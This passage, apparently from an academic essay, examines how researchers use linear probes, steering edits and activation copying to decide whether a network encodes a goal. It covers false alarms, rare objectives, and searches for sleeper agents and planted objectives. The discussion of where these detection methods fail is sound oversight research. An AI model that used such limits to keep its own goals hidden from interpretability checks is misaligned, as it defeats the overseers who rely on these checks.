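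Researchers have less freedom to fit a map to the result they want if they derive it from how the network works. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network whose first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two numbers are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so comparing them is a natural way to read off whether the inputs are equal. Researchers can see this from the weights without training a map, but they usually can't read the mechanism of a large language model so easily.

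An intervention is much better evidence if researchers fix the map before seeing how the edits affect the output. The Sokoban study met this condition because it trained its probes to predict the agent's plans, not to make the edits succeed. Copying a whole activation also avoids the problem because it requires no map, but it can't isolate the goal.

Researchers can check whether these restrictions are strong enough by running the same search on networks that lack the goal, which estimates the false-alarm rate. If the search finds a successful map for every such network, finding one for the network under study is no evidence that it has the goal.

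Networks with random weights are convenient for comparison, but their activations may differ too much from those of trained networks. For example, the two smallest Pythia models never learned the task with the names, and the nonlinear maps worked less well on them after training than before. A closer comparison would be a network trained on the same inputs for another purpose, such as describing a room instead of moving through it.

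### Whether the restriction has to be linear

Some restriction is necessary, but it does not have to be linearity. The onion probe, for example, was nonlinear, but the researchers limited it to one procedure based on the network's gates. Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation is easy to adapt to such cases by replacing Wh + b with another class of functions fixed in advance.

Requiring the encoding to be linear is not always restrictive enough either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorized most of the random labels. Sutter and colleagues found that interventions using linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. They suspect that even these maps had learned part of the task.

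Linear maps are still a sensible first choice. They are easy to train, and a neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the activation, so information that a linear probe can read is probably easy for the network to use. The Pythia experiments also provide some support for linear maps, because they did well mainly when the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't justify the inference formally.

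A restriction loses much of its value if researchers relax it after every failure. Suppose they try ten kinds of map on a network without the goal, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one map will give one. Researchers can explore many kinds of map on one set of runs, but they should then choose one and test it on new runs.

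If the chosen map fails on the new runs, the failure is evidence against the goal only to the extent that the network would have encoded the goal in a form the map can read. An unrestricted search could not provide even this limited evidence, because there would always be a more complicated map to try, and according to the theorem one of them would eventually succeed for any goal that fits the agent's behaviour.

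## Linearity as a working assumption or as a tested premise

Researchers have to restrict the encodings they search for, and most choose linear ones. The table compares eight searches for linear encodings that found little or nothing. The weekday row is a calculation for an ideal heptagon, and the others are experiments.

| Network | What the search was for | Premise at fault | What repaired it | What the failure had shown |
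|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello transformer | Black and white discs | Labels | "Mine" and "yours" as labels | Colour is not linearly readable |
| GRU with 64 entries | The whole list of tokens | Linearity | Removing one token at a time | The list is not linearly readable all at once |
| Language models on weekdays | The day's number, from one direction | One dimension per feature | A probe with two outputs | Almost nothing |
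| Llama-3.1-8B on months | The answer's place on the circle of months | Labels | Treating the answer as a sum | The answer was not yet in calendar form |
| GPT-OSS-20B in a grid | The contents of each cell | Design of the probe | Untested; one probe per cell might work | Nothing about the encoding |
| Sokoban agent | A list of future moves | Perhaps none | Not needed; probes for routes worked | The agent probably has no linear list |
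| Small classifiers | The task, from raw weights | A shared pattern of weights for each task | Untested; comparing outputs might work | The raw weights have no simple shared pattern |
| Language models with planted rules | The rule | Perhaps that an internal state encodes the rule | Tools that measure effects on the output | Little about the encoding |

The assumption of linearity was clearly at fault in only one of the eight failures, the GRU. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the weekday circle as compatible with linearity, as does Olah. Blaming nonlinear encoding for all eight failures would have been wrong most of the time. But the eight are not a random sample, so they provide little evidence about how common nonlinear encodings are.

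### Grounds for a default

Part of the case for assuming linearity comes from theory. Lee and colleagues set out the key step in the work of Park and colleagues (2023), which the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* summarizes. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last activation h by an output vector u for that token. When we compare two tokens, the softmax denominator cancels:

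log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The right-hand side is a projection onto a fixed vector, up to a scale factor. In the last layer, the model's preference for "queen" over "king" is therefore linear by construction. This does not explain why other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", should have nearly the same vector.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. The next token settles all of them, while the context settles only some. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. Suppose the model has learned that, whenever the context leaves gender open, the odds of female to male are the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Then for all such contexts,

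h · (u_queen − u_king) = h · (u_woman − u_man)

The two difference vectors therefore have the same projection onto each of these activations, and so onto the space that the activations span.

Real language rarely meets this condition exactly, and Jiang and colleagues call it restrictive. They also prove that gradient descent can align the vectors without it, but only for a simplified training problem with two contexts, each determining a different value of the concept. In this problem, training changes the output vectors but not the contexts' activations.

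These results only weakly support the assumption that networks represent goals linearly, because they apply only to the last layer. In their survey, Lee and colleagues found nonlinear representations most often in that layer, where the theory should work best.

Park and colleagues' theory also requires concepts that show in a single token. Nguyen and Leng (2025) argue in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that this limits the theory's use for complex or context-dependent concepts. An agent's goal is probably such a concept, since it affects a long series of moves and there may be no pair of tokens that differ only in the goal. Nguyen and Leng instead estimate a concept's direction from differences between activations. But they define a concept as a unit vector, so their method assumes linearity and gives no independent reason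 to expect it.

Experimental results provide better support for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective and truthfulness, among others. Their list also includes features such as sycophancy, refusal and deception, which are much closer to goals than the gender of a noun is. Many of the results come from middle layers. Still, they point out that evidence that one feature is linear does not establish that another is, and that results from one model may not hold for the next.

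Researchers can also have good reason to work with a hypothesis they aren't sure of. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the linear hypothesis "isn't a trivial claim", though they think evidence and theory support it. With a definite hypothesis, researchers know what to look for and can notice failures more easily. Even a false hypothesis can be productive. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824 while wrongly treating heat as an indestructible fluid. The same reasoning makes counterexamples valuable, as Csordás and colleagues point out.

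This gives researchers a reason to look for goals represented as directions, but it doesn't justify concluding that a goal is absent when they find no such direction.

### Biased searches and rare facts

Csordás and colleagues complain that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions. If they are right, the long list of linear features is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because these methods would find only linear features whether networks encode 90% of their features linearly or 10%. Lee and colleagues' survey lists nearly 40 papers that use the hypothesis to justify a method, and only one that studies when it holds. It also describes a nonlinear probe by White and colleagues (2021) that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

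A linear method can at least show its limits by failing, as the search for subspaces in the small GRUs did. But in that case the researchers already knew that the state contained the list, an advantage that a researcher looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), is the one paper on when the hypothesis holds. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they followed Hernandez and colleagues in fitting a linear function from the subject's activation to the last activation, from which the model predicts the object. They estimated the function's matrix, W, by measuring how small changes in the first activation affected the second and averaging over eight examples.

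They scored each formula by its *causality*, the share of edits based on it that change the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model predict that he plays the guitar. They then counted how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, which for the OLMo models meant searching about two trillion tokens.

In OLMo, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together. Average causality was more than 0.9, which the researchers consider nearly perfectly linear, when the average number of co-occurrences was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that were frequent enough already had good linear formulas after 41 billion training tokens, about 2% of the total.

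The relation between stars and their constellations was an exception to the usual link between linearity and knowledge. OLMo-7B evidently knew most of these facts, since it named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but the linear formula captured them badly, with a causality of only 44%. The stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average.

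Failing to find a linear formula for some relations doesn't establish that the model stores them nonlinearly, because the researchers tried one way of estimating the formula and another might have worked. Lee and colleagues sensibly list rare relations under "representation not found". The frequency result is also a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues did not train models on text with altered frequencies. They describe the threshold as a strict cut-off in their conclusion, but say in their abstract that linear formulas can form below it.

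The experiments covered only facts. If the same pattern holds for goals, a linear search would be most likely to miss objectives that were rare in training. An agent trained on a single task encounters its goal in every episode, but a language model might pick up an objective from a few scattered documents. Tests on planted objectives would then overstate how well the method works, because researchers usually train those objectives into a model with many examples.

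### Stating a claim about a goal

Because linearity holds for some features and not others, Lee and colleagues' definition limits each claim to one model, location, feature and distribution of inputs, with a set tolerance for error. For a goal, this means making separate claims about how the network forms it and how the network uses it.

For an agent that walks to a red or a blue door, a claim about formation might be that a linear probe applied after the third layer can predict which door the agent is heading for, with an error rate of at most 5% in mazes of a certain kind. A claim about use would be that changing the encoded door from red to blue makes the agent walk to the blue door.

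Under this definition, a goal that never varies counts as linearly represented in any network. Suppose the agent heads for the red door in every maze, so the label is always "red". A probe with W = 0 and an offset b that always gives the answer "red" makes no errors on this agent or on any other network given the same label. If the agent heads for the red door in 96% of mazes, the same probe is wrong in only 4% of them and still meets the 5% tolerance. The tolerance therefore has to be well below the error of the best constant guess, and an unchanging goal needs a different test.

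Researchers also have to fix the error tolerance in advance, because the conclusion can depend on it. The linear probe for subgoals in the model trained on expert agents was wrong about 50% of the time, so the subgoals count as linearly represented if the tolerance is 55% but not if it is 40%.

Yao and colleagues would add that the claim should specify what kind of linear object it is about. A probe vector is used to read a value from an activation, while a steering vector is added to the activation to change it. Both are lists of d numbers, but they respond differently when the coordinates change. For example, multiplying the first entry of every activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that entry by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. After this change, a steering vector (1, 1) has to become (10, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe vector (1, 1) has to become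 (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2.

Yao and colleagues show that this can happen in transformers, where queries and keys, the vectors that attention heads compare with one another, can undergo such changes without affecting the output. If someone found a probe vector nearly perpendicular to a steering vector for queries or keys and concluded that the model does not use what the probe detects, that conclusion would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Lee and colleagues' test of formation does not have this weakness, because W can adjust to compensate.

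### When nonlinearity is a fair explanation

When a linear probe fails to find a goal, researchers can always reply that the network encodes the goal nonlinearly. Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists should accept such an added hypothesis only if it makes their theory more testable.

One of Popper's examples of a bad addition also explained away a null result. Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper later conceded that this suggestion was testable, though less so than relativity, so a hypothesis can be more or less *ad hoc*.

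The hypothesis that the agent encodes its destination nonlinearly is highly ad hoc, because it explains away the failed prediction without making a new one. The hypothesis that the agent encodes the bearing of its destination on a circle is much better, because it predicts that a probe with two outputs will succeed and that moving the activation to another point on the circle will redirect the agent.

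Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, developed a related standard in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argued that scientists protect a *hard core* of claims by adjusting a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions. He saw nothing wrong with this in itself. An adjustment is *progressive* if it makes new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. It is *degenerating* if it only accommodates known results.

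Researchers differ on which claims belong to the core. In the Othello case, Nanda kept linearity and gave up the labels, while Csordás and colleagues gave up linearity and kept the claim that the network stores the list. Both changes were progressive, because they led to new edits that worked. The onion edits in particular could easily have failed, as most such edits did in networks of the same size trained without feedback.

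The onion hypothesis also has untested consequences. Csordás and colleagues found that networks readily use the code even with 16-bit numbers, but they don't know how many tokens it can hold. If each token is 0.4 times the size of the one before, as in their toy model, the ninth is about 0.0007 times the size of the first. Rounding the state more coarsely should therefore corrupt the end of the list first. There would be no obvious reason for a network with a separate subspace for each position to fail in that order.

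The suggestion that GPT-OSS-20B encodes its grid nonlinearly does not meet Lakatos's standard, because it does not specify a code that anyone could test.

Defenders of linearity can break the same rule by redefining a feature whenever a counterexample appears. Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" was such a redefinition, but it was legitimate because the steering experiments then supported it.

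Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to produce a progressive result, since a struggling programme may recover. Astronomers can accept this, but someone deciding whether to release an agent can't wait indefinitely for a successful theory of how it encodes goals. Until the proposed encoding has yielded a successful prediction, doubt about linearity is only an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for a conclusion without being evidence that the conclusion is false.

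### Searching, finding and ruling out

Whether researchers need to test linearity could depend on what they claim. They could assume it while searching for a goal, and if they found one and confirmed it with an intervention, they would need no separate argument for linearity. But to claim that a goal was absent, they would first have to test whether the network would have encoded it linearly.

Assuming linearity is easy to defend as a rule for searching. If the assumption is wrong, the search misses something that another method might find later. Linear searches also take little effort, and the one for sleeper agents needed only two short texts. The harm comes when people stop searching and treat the lack of a finding as evidence that there is nothing to find.

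A positive finding supports linearity only in the sense that the experiment tested. The onion edit worked in both the small and the largest GRUs, although they stored the list differently, so a successful edit can be compatible with more than one description of the code. Conversely, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction exists for manipulating it. This limit doesn't weaken the goal attribution, which depends on how the agent's behaviour changed and not on the exact geometry of the code.

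Claims that a goal is absent require testing linearity, but that test is far from sufficient on its own. In the earlier example, where linearity and three other premises each held with probability 0.9, a failed probe lowered the probability that the network had the goal from 50% to about 26%. If tests raise confidence in linearity to 0.99, the figure falls only to about 22%, because the other premises can still fail. If all four premises are at 0.99, it falls to about 4%. Researchers who worked only on linearity would therefore gain little, and in most of the cases in the table a different premise failed.

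No one can test directly whether an unknown goal is linear, but researchers can test similar quantities in the same layers, as with the Sokoban agent's routes, or plant an objective in a similar model and measure how often their methods miss it. General statistical tests are a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues explain that such a test might reject the hypothesis that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, but this would not show that any particular feature is linear.

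### Known and unknown goals

This approach still assumes that an unknown goal resembles the known ones. A search that finds routes and planted objectives might miss a goal that arose in some other way. The "all-or-none" theorem reported in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) offers little support for this assumption. Under the theorem's specific conditions, certain linear properties hold in either all or none of the models that produce the same probability distribution. But a control model with a planted objective will usually behave differently from the model under investigation, so the theorem would not apply. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?*, it is also unclear whether linear structure carries over between visually unrelated kinds of images.

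Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on how far such patterns transfer. They used the quality of the linear formulas in OLMo to train a model that predicts how often a term occurs in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J, which had learned from different text. Its predictions for the objects of relations were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only the probabilities and accuracy of the language model's answers. It did especially badly on the rare relation between stars and constellations. For example, it predicted about 975,000 occurrences of Boötes, the constellation that contains Arcturus, but the true number was 2,817.

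So the pattern carried over reasonably well overall, but poorly in a case that differed in a known way. This supports choosing controls that resemble the suspected goal in whatever respects seem to affect linearity. For example, researchers could plant some objectives with thousands of examples and others with a few dozen. If linear searches missed the rare ones more often, a null result would be weaker evidence that a suspected goal was absent when that goal was likely to have been rare in training. Researchers would still have to assume that the controls resemble the suspected goal, but the assumption would be narrower and people could use data to argue about it.

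### Encodings without end

Researchers can reach a defeasible conclusion without excluding every nonlinear encoding, which no set of tests could do because there are infinitely many. They need to exclude only those they have a specific reason to suspect, which they can sometimes identify from the task. Engels and colleagues cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who predicted that a transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process would represent the probabilities of the next token in a fractal pattern, and then confirmed it.

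Researchers can also get evidence of absence without assuming any particular encoding. Suppose they copy the whole activation at some location from a run in which the agent heads for the blue door into a run in which it heads for the red one. If the agent changes course, the result is ambiguous, because the copy includes everything else in the activation. But if the agent still goes to the red door, and the same thing happens with many other pairs of runs, then whatever that location encodes about the destination, linearly or otherwise, probably doesn't determine where the agent goes. Copying the whole activation makes this null result stronger, because it leaves out nothing encoded at that location.

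Such a null result applies only to the locations the researchers copied. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying one layer at a time never changed the move, but copying all layers together did, so the information must have been available in more than one place. The method also needs two runs in which the agent pursues different outcomes, so it cannot test for an unchanging aim like the Sokoban agent's.
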